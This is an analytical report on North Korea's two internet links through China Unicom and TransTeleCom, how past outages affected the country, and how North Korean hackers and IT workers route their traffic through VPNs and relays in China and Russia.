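Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more loosely, as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. North Korea's links would fit that definition, but so would many ordinary relations between a supplier and a customer, which makes it less useful for explaining what is special about North Korea's case.

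One of the main objections to Farrell and Newman's account comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the older theory of interdependence. They expect lopsided networks to even out as "structural holes", or missing connections, fill in. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs tend to reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. North Korea is only one small case, but here the objection seems right on the most important point, because a single extra connection ended China's ability to cut the country off alone. New connections have been slow to appear, however. The second carrier took seven years to arrive, no third has followed in the nine years since, and North Korea's only other land neighbour is South Korea.

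### Carriers further out

The hubs here are the large international carriers that connect China Unicom and TransTeleCom to the rest of the internet. Any of them could refuse routes that end in Star JV's network number, 131279. An accident in 2025 gives some idea of what would happen if one did.

The owner of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. Many carriers discard routes that break these rules. On March 18, 2025, North Korea's first such record allowed nothing smaller than the whole /22, although Star JV announces four /24s. All four routes became invalid. Madory followed what happened to two of them:

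- On the Chinese side, Arelion was the first large carrier to drop the route, and almost a hundred of the observation points that contribute to a public BGP archive lost it. GTT and Verizon followed. Cogent briefly became a popular way around them, until it dropped the route too. Hurricane Electric, Orange and the Italian carrier Sparkle never did, and about 100 observation points could still see the route.
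- On the Russian side, PCCW and Zayo accounted for the biggest early losses, and Cogent was the last to go.

North Korea published corrected records more than 16 hours later. The new records are valid whichever carrier passes on the routes, so they would not interfere with failover.

A deliberate boycott by the same carriers would therefore make North Korea unreachable from much of the internet but not all of it, and traffic would shift to the carriers that did not take part. A boycott would also be easier to evade than a cut by China Unicom. If China Unicom let North Koreans use some of its own addresses, the path would end in China Unicom's network, AS4837, and a European carrier could not tell their traffic from that of millions of Chinese customers. To stop it, the European carrier would have to refuse all traffic from China Unicom.

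The United States has considered something close to that, for reasons that have nothing to do with North Korea. The 2022 decision against China Unicom's subsidiary, which an appeals court upheld in 2024, did not stop American carriers from exchanging traffic with the parent company. Verizon and Cogent were carrying the parent's North Korean route in March 2025. On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed new limits on companies that US agencies consider a security risk, including China Unicom's subsidiary. It also asked whether to bar American carriers from connecting with them, even at data centres and the sites where networks join their cables.

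China Unicom's subsidiary objected that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between China and the United States, and that a ban on interconnecting with them would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network, according to Qi (2026), in *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, worried most about a ban on indirect connections, which run through a third company. It told the FCC that such a ban could cut the United States off from parts of the world, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026). The FCC's latest measure, approved on November 19, 2026, cuts the Chinese carriers' direct access to American phone numbers to reduce illegal automated calls. It does not affect internet routes. The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom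 firms’ phone number access* (2026) reports that Beijing called the measure "malicious" and warned of countermeasures.

A ban on connections would give the United States some of the legal means to shut others out that Farrell and Newman found it lacked in 2019, but it would be a clumsy tool against North Korea. If it covered only direct connections, traffic between North Korea and the United States could go through a carrier in a third country. If it also covered indirect ones, Americans would lose access to much of China's internet along with North Korea's websites. The address block 175.45.177.0/24 would still be reachable through Russia, and Star JV could ask TransTeleCom to carry the rest.

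## What happened when North Korea went offline

There is no public evidence that China Unicom or TransTeleCom has ever cut North Korea off on purpose. But the country's network has gone down many times for other reasons, and these outages are the closest thing to a test of how a cut would affect North Korean hacking.

| Date | Length | What went down | Cause, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22–23, 2014 | About 9.5 hours, then shorter failures for days | All four prefixes, on the only link (China) | Probably a flood of traffic from unknown attackers |
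| September 22–30, 2017 | About eight days | Internet access for a spy agency's hackers | US Cyber Command |
| From January 26, 2022 | On and off into February | Almost all websites | One American, Alejandro Caceres |
| March 18–19, 2025 | More than 16 hours | Routes on both links, in much of the world | An error in North Korea's own routing record |
| June 7, 2025 | Several hours | Both links | Unknown, possibly internal |
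| October 20–21, 2026 | 32 hours, on and off | More than 40 official websites | Probably a flood of traffic from unknown attackers |

The table leaves out some smaller or less well documented cases. In March 2013 North Korea had connection problems for most of a day and a half and blamed the United States, according to Satter (2014), in *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties*. Nobody has publicly confirmed the cause. During the outages of August 2015, Aben saw the connection fail for 15 minutes, recover for 20 and then fail for three hours, which he thought could indicate a malfunction.

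### December 2014

In November 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. They published gigabytes of company files and threatened cinemas. On December 19 President Obama blamed North Korea and promised to "respond proportionally". That weekend North Korea's connection became unstable, and on December 22 it failed completely. Dyn, a company that monitored internet routes, put the outage at nine hours and 31 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014). All four of Star JV's prefixes depended on China Unicom at the time, so Star JV had no backup carrier.

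The outage was most likely due to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a network so much traffic that legitimate traffic can't get through. This one used servers that tell other computers the time. The attacker sends such a server a short request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends the victim a much longer reply. *North Korea’s Internet Still Unstable, Following U.S. Accusations* (Lemos, 2014) reported that the security company Arbor Networks saw the attack start on December 18 and grow over the next few days.

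The denial-of-service attack was small by the standards of the time. According to Computerworld's *Garden-variety DDoS attack knocks North Korea off the Internet*, it peaked at just under 6 gigabits per second over the weekend, while Ofer Gayer of the security firm Incapsula estimated North Korea's total bandwidth at 2.5 gigabits per second. If both figures are right, the attackers were sending more than twice what the connection could carry. They also targeted the two name servers for most North Korean websites. Without those servers, the sites are hard to find from abroad even if the rest of the network is working.

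Nobody has established who caused the outage. Lizard Squad, a group of vandals known for attacking online games, hinted on Twitter that it was responsible, and an account linked to the activist collective Anonymous briefly claimed credit. In *US did not 'hack back' against North Korea*, Bridis and Lederman (2015) reported that two senior US officials had said anonymously that it was not an American operation. Two months later Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, called the outage retaliation for the Sony hack but did not say who was behind the outage, according to The Japan Times (2015). The Daily Beast's unnamed sources, quoted by Yonhap, then offered a way to reconcile the two statements. They said that the United States had run limited operations against North Korea before the blackout, but that these had not caused it.

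The technical evidence fits amateurs better than a government. The attack began the day before Obama's promise. According to Xconomy's *A Bad Week for North Korea’s Rickety Internet, But Who’s to Blame?*, Doug Madory, then at Dyn, said it would be surprising if a state had needed hours to take down such a tiny network. A Chinese cutoff is even less likely, although Washington had just asked Beijing for help over the Sony hack. Dyn's chief scientist, James Cowie, thought a cut cable and a disconnection by the carrier were both unlikely. A carrier can disconnect a customer by no longer passing on its routes, so it would not need to make them unstable for two days first.

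The failures that month may not all have had the same cause. *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014) reports that on December 27, journalists for China's Xinhua news agency in North Korea found both the internet and the mobile 3G network at a standstill for at least two hours. A flood of traffic from abroad wouldn't normally stop a domestic phone network, but a power failure could.

None of these reports describes a drop in North Korean hacking. The outage also came too late to protect Sony, because the hackers had already copied the files and published many of them.

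### Cyber Command's operation of 2017

The 2017 attack is the only one of the six aimed at North Korean hackers. US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's attacks on computer networks, flooded servers with traffic at the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency behind much of the country's hacking. The operation followed a directive President Trump signed early in his first term. SecurityWeek's *U.S. Cyber Command Launched DDoS Attack Against North Korea*, which draws on a Washington Post report, dates it from September 22 to 30.

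It also produced the only direct sign that losing internet access hindered North Korean hackers. A US official told the Post that some of them "griped" that the loss was interfering with their work, according to the Benton Institute's *President Trump signed presidential directive ordering actions to pressure North Korea*. This suggests that at least some of the agency's hackers depended on the servers or connections that the Americans had flooded. But the official worked for the government that carried out the attack, and complaints don't show that the hackers broke into fewer networks or stole less. The officials also described the effects as temporary.

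It isn't clear where the flooded machines were. Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason argued in *America the Meek* that the United States must have attacked equipment in other countries, because most North Korean hackers operate abroad. If it instead flooded the agency's headquarters, hackers abroad could have kept working but might have lost touch with Pyongyang. Sean Sullivan of the security firm F-Secure thought losing contact could force them onto other channels, which someone might be monitoring. Either way, the complaints do not show that cutting the two carriers' links would have the same effect, because an attack on chosen servers can hit hackers who never use those links.

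In *Lost in Cyber Translation?*, Borghard assessed the operation as a threat rather than a way to stop hackers. She concluded that it was a poor threat because North Korea could withstand a short disruption with little harm, and Trump's threats of war on Twitter made the message harder to interpret. She acknowledged that the public might not know everything about the operation.

The United States had reasons not to go further. American officials feared they would lose intelligence if they cut off North Korea's internet, according to C4ISRNET (2018). They also worried that China might mistake an attack passing through its networks for an attack on China. Rustici thought even the limited operation revealed too much. The hackers could tell from it that the United States knew which machines they used, and the leak about their complaints suggested that someone was listening to them.

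The Russian link appeared on October 1, a day after the operation ended, and SecurityWeek raised the possibility that North Korea had opened it in response. However, TransTeleCom had registered the KPOST-NET2 block ten days before the attack started, which suggests that the company and Korea Posts were already preparing. The attack may still have sped up their work. Bryce Boland of FireEye told Reuters that the second connection would also help North Korea direct its cyber operations, according to The Spokesman-Review's *North Korea appears to have new Internet connection*.

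### One man in 2022

Alejandro Caceres, an American hacker whom North Korean hackers had previously targeted, disrupted North Korea's internet in early 2022 despite the country's second carrier. Almost all of its websites went down on January 26, and the disruptions continued into February. Na reports in *Sharpened Knife for Retaliation"... US Hacker Disables North Korea's Internet Network* that Caceres claimed responsibility under the name P4x in an interview published by the magazine Wired on February 2. He later gave his real name. Reddy (2024) reports in *Why a private US citizen decided to take down North Korea’s internet* that Caceres found the attack easier than persuading the US government afterwards that he had been right to do it.

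The method may have resembled the one used in 2014, since the port Team Cymru singled out in January 2022 is the one time servers use. A second carrier is little help against such an attack because both links lead to Star JV's own routers and servers, and an overwhelmed server in Pyongyang is unreachable through either link.

Caceres showed that North Korea's public websites are easy to disable. His attack is much weaker evidence that the country's hackers are easy to disrupt, because they can work from addresses that nobody has connected with North Korea, while a website has to stay at an address that anyone can look up.

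### The faulty record of March 2025

In March 2025 North Korea made itself unreachable from much of the internet without any attack. The cause was an error in a route origin authorization, or ROA, the technical name for the signed record of who may announce a block of addresses. An ROA can set a maximum prefix length, which limits how small the announced pieces may be. Madory reconstructed what happened:

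1. Before March 18 North Korea had no ROA. Carriers that check routes against these records found nothing about Star JV's, and carriers normally accept a route in that case.
2. At 09:30:15 UTC on March 18, APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, signed North Korea's first ROA. It named the right network, AS131279, but set the maximum length at 22.
3. Star JV was announcing its addresses as four /24s. Since 24 is more than 22, all four routes now broke the rule in North Korea's own record, and carriers that checked them classed them as invalid.
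4. From about 09:36 many international carriers, though not all, stopped using the routes, and their customers lost their usual path to North Korea.
5. More than 16 hours after the first record, North Korea published additional ROAs that covered the /24s, and the routes became valid for the first time.

The maximum length is optional, and operators following a 2022 best practice leave it out. An ROA without a maximum length covers only the exact block it names, so Star JV would still have needed a separate ROA for each /24 rather than one for the whole /22.

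An error is the simpler explanation, though Madory also considered whether somebody had done this deliberately. A maximum length that is too short is the most common error Madory finds in ROAs, and hundreds of invalid routes are on the internet at any time. But in 2024 an intruder got into the registry account of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, and caused an outage by publishing false ROAs. Anyone with access to North Korea's account could have done the same without sending any traffic to Pyongyang.

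Of the six outages, this one is closest to a cut by outside carriers, but it left North Korean hackers several ways to reach the outside internet. China Unicom and TransTeleCom kept passing on the routes. Someone in Pyongyang working through a relay server on China Unicom's own network might not have noticed the outage. The North Korean record also covered only Star JV's 1,024 addresses, so it didn't affect the block on loan from China Unicom or TransTeleCom's blocks near the border.

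### Two failures with both carriers in place

On June 7, 2025, North Korea's government websites and official news services went offline for several hours. Researchers thought the cause might be internal because the connections through China and Russia were both affected, according to The Star's *Experts*. That is reasonable, since the two carriers are separate companies in different countries and are unlikely to fail together by chance. A power cut or a broken router in Pyongyang could stop both links at once. But so could an attack on equipment the links share, or a joint decision by Beijing and Moscow, though nothing suggests they made one.

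The outage of October 2026 is better documented. The flood of traffic that Madory saw began at about 11 a.m. Pyongyang time on October 20, and websites started to fail. The trouble lasted 32 hours and affected more than 40 official sites, including those of the foreign ministry and the state news agency KCNA, according to Goh. Madory's explanation, a denial-of-service attack, is more convincing than that of experts quoted in South Korean media, who thought unreliable power might be to blame. Power problems could explain why servers stopped, but not why traffic surged from several countries at once.

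The reports differ on how complete the outage was. Reddy (2026), in *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline in mysterious outage*, wrote on October 21 that virtually all the sites had been offline for more than a day. Reuters (2026), in *North Korean websites hit by intermittent outages, analysts say*, reported that many, including KCNA's, were accessible at 00:43 GMT that morning, less than 23 hours after the attack began. The sites were probably offline intermittently rather than continuously.

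Reuters also reports how long North Korea's BGP routes were disrupted, which matters more for hacking. Telecom Observer, a monitoring service, detected disruption from 18:10 to 23:50 GMT on October 20, which is five hours and 40 minutes, or about 18 percent of the 32 hours. For most of the remaining time, the routes were apparently in place even when North Korea's websites didn't load. People in Pyongyang may have had a slow connection during those hours, or a good one if the attackers were flooding only the web servers.

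### Comparing the outages with thefts

The October attack ended about eight days before the Binance theft of October 29, the largest on record. If the FBI is right that North Korea was responsible for the theft, 32 hours of problems on the country's home network did not prevent it, even though the thieves were probably already preparing at the time.

Other outages came within weeks of a big theft. Thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a network used for an online game, on March 23, 2022, eight weeks after Caceres's attack began. By mid-April the United States had blamed North Korea for the theft, which a headline in Fortune's *Hackers* called one of the largest crypto heists in history. The Bybit theft was on February 21, 2025, 25 days before the faulty routing record. North Korean hackers were also active well after the outages of 2025. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign in which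 they began impersonating a former mining-company executive in early February 2026 and took over an investor's Telegram account in early March.

These dates show that North Korean hacking survived the outages, which nobody seriously doubted. They can't show whether it slowed during them, because large thefts are too rare. TRM Labs counted 100 incidents from 2017 to the end of October 2026, or about one every 36 days. Suppose that thefts happen at random times and that outages have no effect on them. The chance that no theft falls within a particular 32-hour period is then

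e^(−32 / (36 × 24)) ≈ 0.96

or 96 percent. Even over the eight days of Cyber Command's operation the chance would be about 80 percent. An outage without a theft is therefore what one should expect whether or not outages hinder thieves. It would take about 27 outages as long as the one in October 2026 to cover the time in which one theft normally happens.

The date of a theft is also a poor guide to when the hackers were working. The impersonation that Fortune describes went on for weeks, and a few hours without internet might have delayed a message without changing the outcome. Even if an outage delayed a theft by a day, comparing dates afterwards wouldn't show it, because outsiders don't know when the theft would otherwise have happened.

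Some of the longest disruptions also fell largely at night in Pyongyang. The main failure of December 2014 began between 1 and 2 a.m. and ended before noon. The routing error of March 2025 took effect at about 6:36 p.m. and lasted until after 10:30 the next morning. In October 2026 the routes were unstable from 3:10 to 8:50 a.m. When Recorded Future studied North Koreans' internet use in 2017, they were busiest online during the day and evening. Hackers may work different hours, especially if their targets are in America, but ordinary office workers would have been off work for much of each disruption.

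Outsiders also can't see what the hackers did during the outages. When a website in Pyongyang stops responding, a monitoring company can tell that its own requests aren't getting through, but not whether someone in the same city can still connect to a server in China. Some of Aben's queries in August 2015 still got answers even though the routes had vanished from BGP. And if a hacker did lose the connection, a colleague in another country could have taken over.

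A better test would use the victims' records. Suppose a company was watching an intruder in its network on October 20, 2026, and the intruder's commands stopped at 18:10 GMT and resumed at 23:50. That would be good evidence that the person typing them depended on Star JV's routes. If the commands continued without a break, the company would know that this intruder did not depend on those routes. We could conclude little about North Korean hacking in general from one such case, but a few dozen would be more useful than any list of thefts.

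The outages don't show that a longer cut would be harmless to North Korean hackers. All of them ended within days or let some traffic through, so a hacker who depended on the links could wait. China and Russia could close the links for months, and anyone who still worked through them would then have to find another connection or move abroad. The complaints of 2017 suggest that some people did work through the links, but not how many or how long they would have needed to switch.

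The outages show that North Korea's network is easy to disrupt. A flood of about 6 gigabits per second was probably enough in 2014, one person was enough in 2022, and a wrong number in one record was enough in 2025. This does not make North Korean hacking easy to stop, because the hackers can work from any address in the world, while the attackers of 2014, 2022 and 2026 had a published list of 1,024 addresses to target.

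## How North Korean hackers connect to their targets

Hackers working for North Korea rarely connect to a victim directly. They usually connect to a virtual private network (VPN), then to a relay server, and from there to the victim. The VPN company can see the hacker's address, but the relay receives only the VPN's address, and the victim receives only the relay's. Some hackers use several relays, and others skip the VPN.

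Star JV's links carry an attack's traffic only between the hacker and the first machine abroad, and only if the hacker has a North Korean IP address. After that, the traffic runs between computers in other countries. The table shows where three hackers' traffic crosses the links.

| Part of the path | Operator in Pyongyang | Operator in Dandong, China | Operator on a Russian address near the border |
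|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to VPN | Crosses Star JV's links | Does not (uses a Chinese connection) | Does not use Star JV's routes, but may use the same cable |
| VPN to relay | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Relay to victim | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Reports to Pyongyang | Stay inside the country | Cross the links if they go to a Star JV address | Cross the links if they go to a Star JV address |

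### An operator in Pyongyang

The best-documented path out of the country appears in SecurityScorecard's *Operation Phantom Circuit* (2025), which investigated attacks on software developers between September 2024 and January 2025. The hackers hid malicious code in working software packages. When a developer ran one, the code sent passwords and other data from the developer's computer to a control server the hackers had rented. In December 2024 alone, the hackers used three of these servers against 1,225 victims. *The Phantom Circuit* (Sherstobitoff, 2025), a conference paper on the same operation, puts the total at over 1,500 developers.

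To find out who ran the servers, the investigators used Team Cymru's traffic records to reconstruct this chain:

1. Six Star JV addresses connected to Astrill, a commercial VPN.
2. Astrill's servers connected to a handful of addresses registered to Sky Freight Limited in the Russian border town of Khasan.
3. Those addresses connected to the control servers, where the operators managed the attack.
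4. The victims' computers connected to the same control servers.

Only the first step crossed Star JV's links. At least four of the six addresses are in 175.45.178.0/24, a prefix that has used both links, so either carrier could have handled the traffic.

The reconstruction depends on timing. On December 2, 2024, for example, a North Korean address connected to an Astrill server, which immediately connected to one of the Khasan addresses. Many customers can share a VPN server, so one match could be a coincidence. But the pattern recurred, and one North Korean address used the same route throughout January 2025. Whether the operators were in Pyongyang is less certain. SecurityScorecard thought it unlikely that outsiders were routing their traffic through such a closed network, but at least one other address in the same prefix seems to respond from somewhere in or near southern China.

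The stolen data probably took a different route from the operators' commands. The transfers SecurityScorecard recorded went from the control servers to Dropbox, an American file-storage service, although the company wrote that the hackers were sending the data back to Pyongyang. One server was connected to Dropbox for a total of five hours and 14 minutes that December. The operators could also search the data on a web page hosted by the control server, so North Korea's links needed to carry only what they chose to look at.

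Some operators take much less care. Kudelski Security's *DPRK Fake IT Workers* (2026) describes an attack team that has used the address 175.45.178.222 for more than five years, sometimes through one relay and sometimes directly. A carrier that wanted to warn victims could easily spot this team. Hackers usually treat relays as disposable. Team Cymru's *Unmasking DPRK Cyber Threat Actors* reports that traffic to one server used by IT workers dropped sharply after the server was publicly exposed on April 8. North Korea has only 1,024 addresses of its own, so it can't discard them as freely.

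### An operator in a Chinese city

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a group of 15 North Koreans who live in the dormitory of a clothing factory in Fengcheng, part of the border city of Dandong. They belong to the Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company, whose director has ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. They build gambling websites for clients and have copied account information from the clients' databases and sold personal data.

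Someone in that dormitory can use an ordinary Chinese internet connection. A typical path would go from there to a VPN, then to a computer in the country where the worker claims to live, and then to the employer. That last computer is often a laptop in an accomplice's home. Ukrainian accomplices gave a North Korean team in Laos remote access to computers in Ukraine, so the team seemed to be working there.

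None of this traffic crosses Star JV's links, so the Dandong team could keep working if both carriers cut North Korea off. China Unicom might provide the dormitory's connection, but it would have to know which of its many domestic accounts to close. The Chinese government could stop the team more directly by sending the workers home. In 2024 it repatriated groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including some IT workers. One of the Monitoring Team's members also gave it a tip about four IT teams, but it has not indicated that it acted on the tip.

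Silent Push's *Astrill VPN* (2025) found that several North Korean hacking groups use Astrill, as do the IT workers. On the server that Team Cymru examined, Astrill accounted for 37.5 percent of the VPN-related connections and Mullvad, another commercial service, for 32.25 percent. An attack from an Astrill address may therefore point to North Korea, but the victim would struggle to tell whether the operator is in Dandong or Pyongyang.

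### Trend Micro's study of the Russian addresses

On April 23, 2025, Feike Hacquebord and Stephen Hilt of Trend Micro published a study linking TransTeleCom addresses to a group of campaigns that the company calls Void Dokkaebi. The hackers pose as recruiters and approach programmers on LinkedIn and similar sites. During a coding test or video interview, they get the applicants to run malware that searches for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In March 2025, the researchers went through the automated interview at BlockNovas, one of the hackers' fake companies. They saw a message that their camera needed a software update, but the update was malware.

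The researchers used Team Cymru's traffic data to trace connections back through the VPNs and relays, and repeatedly found the same Russian addresses behind them. People at these addresses usually connected through Astrill or used remote desktop software, which lets someone control a distant computer. This way, they operated dozens of rented servers, from which they contacted programmers, chatted on Slack and Telegram, and used cryptocurrency services. Occasionally, one of the Russian addresses connected directly to a control server. Trend Micro concluded that the operators had sometimes failed to use a VPN or proxy, exposing their real addresses.

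Two other finds support this. The researchers obtained the January 2025 logs of a proxy program on a hacked cloud server. The logs show a TransTeleCom address, 188.43.33.251, connecting to Astrill, Dropbox, the job site Upwork and several cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers also obtained seven videos on how to set up a control server and crack wallet passwords. The English text in the videos didn't seem to be by a native speaker, and whoever made them was logged in with a BlockNovas account, probably from the same address. The researchers took the videos as a sign that North Korea also works with less skilled foreign accomplices.

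| TransTeleCom addresses | Registered in | Created | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188.43.136.0/24 | Khabarovsk | September 12, 2017 | Two addresses that may receive reports from workers abroad |
| 83.234.227.0/24 | Khasan | June 2, 2023 | Relays in the operation against developers |
| 80.237.84.0/24 | Khasan | September 7, 2024 | Suspected North Korean campaigns |
| 80.237.87.0/24 | Khasan | December 11, 2024 | Suspected North Korean campaigns |
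| 188.43.33.249 to 188.43.33.253 | Unknown | Unknown | Proxy logs, training videos, password cracking |

From these dates, Trend Micro infers that the Russian infrastructure has existed since 2017 and has grown since 2023.

It also identified four addresses that North Koreans abroad apparently use to report home. Two belong to Star JV (175.45.176.21 and 175.45.176.22), and two are in the Khabarovsk block (188.43.136.115 and 188.43.136.116). All four received connections from places with other activity that looked North Korean, such as China, Russia and Pakistan. The researchers had low confidence in the purpose of the Khabarovsk pair, which they inferred from its resemblance to the Star JV pair. If they are right, neither carrier could cut off both pairs alone, because the Star JV pair is in the prefix that the rest of the internet reached only through China in March 2025, while the Khabarovsk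 pair is on TransTeleCom's own network.

### Are the operators in Russia?

Trend Micro suspects that some attacks start at the Russian addresses, while SecurityScorecard thinks the Khasan addresses it found are relays for people in Pyongyang. Both could be right, since different teams may use the same block in different ways. Kudelski Security found that a unit called Team 821-39 uses several of the Sky Freight addresses, and thought the unit might have a presence in Russia. Its evidence came from stealer logs, which are records that password-stealing malware collects from infected computers. In this case, the infected computers belonged to the North Koreans.

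Some of the operators may also be inside North Korea, using Russian IP addresses. Chollima Group, which researches North Korean IT workers, examined infected computers whose addresses pointed to Khabarovsk. All of them had a program called NetKey, which researchers believe people in North Korea use to log in to the outside internet. This is indirect evidence, since someone could have installed the program in North Korea and then taken the computer abroad. But a private line from TransTeleCom into North Korea would explain the findings well. If TransTeleCom dropped Star JV's routes, people on such a line would stay online unless the company also closed the line or cut the cable.

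Location databases can't reliably show where an internet address is used. Kudelski Security's *Inside the DPRK Fake IT Workers Network* (2026) lists Sky Freight's addresses under Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, although TransTeleCom registered them in Khasan, at the other end of Russia. Another address was listed in Moscow in Kudelski's January report and in Khabarovsk in its July report, possibly because TransTeleCom had reassigned it.

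It is also unclear whether any Russians knowingly help the hackers. Trend Micro considers some deliberate cooperation or sharing of infrastructure plausible, with low to medium confidence, mainly because so many of the deeper layers are in Russia. That would also be true if TransTeleCom sold connections without checking how they were used.

The Monitoring Team provides stronger evidence of a business relationship. It reports that TransTeleCom worked to improve North Korea's internet service through the Russian company InvestStroyTrest. According to Kudelski Security, two of the five individual addresses on Trend Micro's list had network names containing "investstroytrest". So at least two of the addresses that Trend Micro associated with hacking seem to have belonged to a company that was helping to connect North Korea. This doesn't show that TransTeleCom or InvestStroyTrest knew what the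 users were doing.

In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Russian citizens and related financial organisations, accusing them of giving North Korean hackers infrastructure and logistical support, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росіяни допомагали північнокорейським хакерам фінансувати військові програми*. If the accusation is correct, some Russians knowingly helped the hackers, though not necessarily through TransTeleCom.

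### What Moscow could do with these addresses

Moscow could use the Russian addresses to act against hackers without the wide and visible effects of closing North Korea's national link. TransTeleCom owns the addresses near the border and presumably knows who pays for each one and where the connection ends. It could disconnect only the five addresses that SecurityScorecard traced, 83.234.227.49 to 83.234.227.53. Public routing data wouldn't show the change, because they cover blocks of addresses rather than single ones.

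China also couldn't undo such a step by offering failover, because Star JV can't move addresses that belong to TransTeleCom to another carrier.

In the operation against developers, TransTeleCom could also have seen Astrill's servers connect to Khasan, and Khasan connect to the control servers. If the operators' traffic also left North Korea over the Russian link, TransTeleCom carried it too and could have compared the connection times itself, without buying records. It could then have told the victims, or Russian police could have visited the customer's premises.

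The company would have to choose carefully what to shut off. Kudelski Security found that the Khabarovsk block and the oldest Khasan block also serve many companies with no connection to North Korea, and that most of the legitimate businesses it identified were in transport. Shutting off a whole block could disconnect a Russian freight company along with the hackers.

The effect would also depend on how the North Koreans use the addresses. Operators in Pyongyang who lost a relay in Khasan could rent another elsewhere, probably within a day. Operators who work in Khasan, or who reach the internet over a private line from there, would lose their own connection. They might get a new one from another Russian carrier, since Kudelski Security saw IT workers using an address in Vladivostok that belongs to Mobile Telesystems. But the Russian government could pressure that company too.

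The North Koreans don't seem very worried about losing the Khasan addresses. By July 2026 the two InvestStroyTrest addresses were inactive and had a different network name, but the Sky Freight addresses were unchanged, almost 18 months after SecurityScorecard had published several of them. The hackers drop a rented server as soon as someone exposes it, so the fact that they kept the Sky Freight addresses suggests that they don't expect TransTeleCom to act.

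China may have a similar option. Kudelski Security's list of address blocks that IT workers use also includes 45.126.3.0/24, which belongs to Cenbong, the company between Star JV and China Unicom. Researchers have published much less about that block than about the Russian ones.

### How many IT workers are in North Korea

North Korea's IT workers take remote technical jobs under false identities. The Monitoring Team published estimates of where these workers were in early 2025.

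| Where the workers are | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 450 | 1,200 |
| China | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Russia | 150 | 300 |
| Laos | 20 | 40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5 | 15 |
| Guinea | 5 | 10 |
| Nigeria and Tanzania | Not given | Under 10 each |
| Cambodia | Unknown | Unknown |

Leaving out Cambodia, these figures add up to between 1,180 and 1,883 workers abroad. The share in North Korea is smallest if the low estimate for home is right along with the high estimates for everywhere else:

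450 / (450 + 1,883) ≈ 19 percent

It is largest in the opposite case:

1,200 / (1,200 + 1,180) ≈ 50 percent

The Monitoring Team's estimates imply that roughly a fifth to a half of the IT workers were in North Korea, or about 35 percent using the middle of each range. The team calls its estimates conservative, and other estimates have been much higher. In 2023 the UN's expert panel put the number abroad at 3,000 to 10,000.

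North Korea is also preparing to base more IT workers at home, where foreign governments can't expel them. The Monitoring Team published images of likely or possible work sites in Sinuiju and Rason, near the Chinese and Russian borders, and in and around Pyongyang. It reports that China Unicom, TransTeleCom and Cenbong have all worked to improve the country's internet service. The companies that could cut North Korea off have therefore been making it easier for IT workers to operate from inside the country.

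It isn't clear that the number of IT workers at home has grown, however. One member state estimated that in 2021 North Korea may have had 1,000 IT workers at home and 3,000 abroad, or 25 percent at home. That share has probably risen since then, but mainly because there are fewer workers abroad. The 2021 figure of 1,000 at home is well within the range for 2025.

Russia could reverse the trend by taking in more North Korean IT workers. According to the Monitoring Team, it might receive between 350 and 1,800 in 2025, many of them on student visas. If 1,800 arrived who were not already counted in the existing total, and nothing else changed, the share working in North Korea would fall to between 11 and 29 percent. More workers would then depend on Russian carriers to connect each day, but as local customers rather than through Star JV.

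These numbers describe IT workers, not the elite hacking units. Most of North Korea's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, where TraderTraitor and three other groups belong to the 110 Research Institute. The Monitoring Team gives no similar breakdown of where those hackers are located. IT workers and hackers do work together and share methods, and some IT workers have stolen cryptocurrency. But 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* criticises the Monitoring Team for treating the two as parts of one system, because many IT workers mainly earn wages and have different skills from hackers. Its example is the 2024 theft of about $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. The thieves, who may have been IT workers, knew the game's code well enough to take the money but struggled to move it. The estimate that a third of IT workers are in North Korea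 is therefore weak evidence of where TraderTraitor's hackers are.

### How much the hackers depend on the links

North Korean hackers probably have little need for Star JV's links. Most IT workers are already abroad, and a hacker can use the same VPN from Dandong as from Pyongyang. Teams also move between countries, including one that left Laos and was working in Vladivostok by late 2023. The Monitoring Team notes that posting workers abroad may give them more reliable internet access and easier contact with banks and accomplices. North Korea therefore had reasons to send workers abroad even when both links worked, and it could send more if the links closed.

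The opposing case rests partly on Pyongyang's control over its hackers and other workers. One of the Monitoring Team's member states believes that for major operations Kim Jong Un probably has a direct line to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and, if necessary, to its individual hacking units. Managers in Pyongyang also want to know what their workers earn. Kudelski Security found an internal network where workers registered their computers and teams on central servers, which also had pages for income, projects and payment addresses. It concluded with low confidence that some workers reached this network from abroad, because some computers were set to foreign time zones, but workers could also use those settings to keep track of a client's working hours.

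Cutting North Korea's internet links probably wouldn't disrupt command and reporting much. An order or a monthly income figure fits in a text message, and North Korea can send one through its embassies or by phone. Two of the four reporting addresses that Trend Micro identified would also still work without Star JV's routes, because they belong to TransTeleCom. A cut would make it harder to supervise teams abroad closely, but those teams could keep working.

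People who work from North Korea every day depend most on the links. A remote employee has to answer messages, attend video calls and hand in code on time, so an employer would notice an absence of several days. By the Monitoring Team's estimates, 450 to 1,200 IT workers are in this position, minus any who use a private line with a Russian or Chinese address. Chollima Group has high confidence that Ryonbong, a North Korean defence conglomerate, runs some of the biggest clusters of IT workers, mostly inside North Korea.

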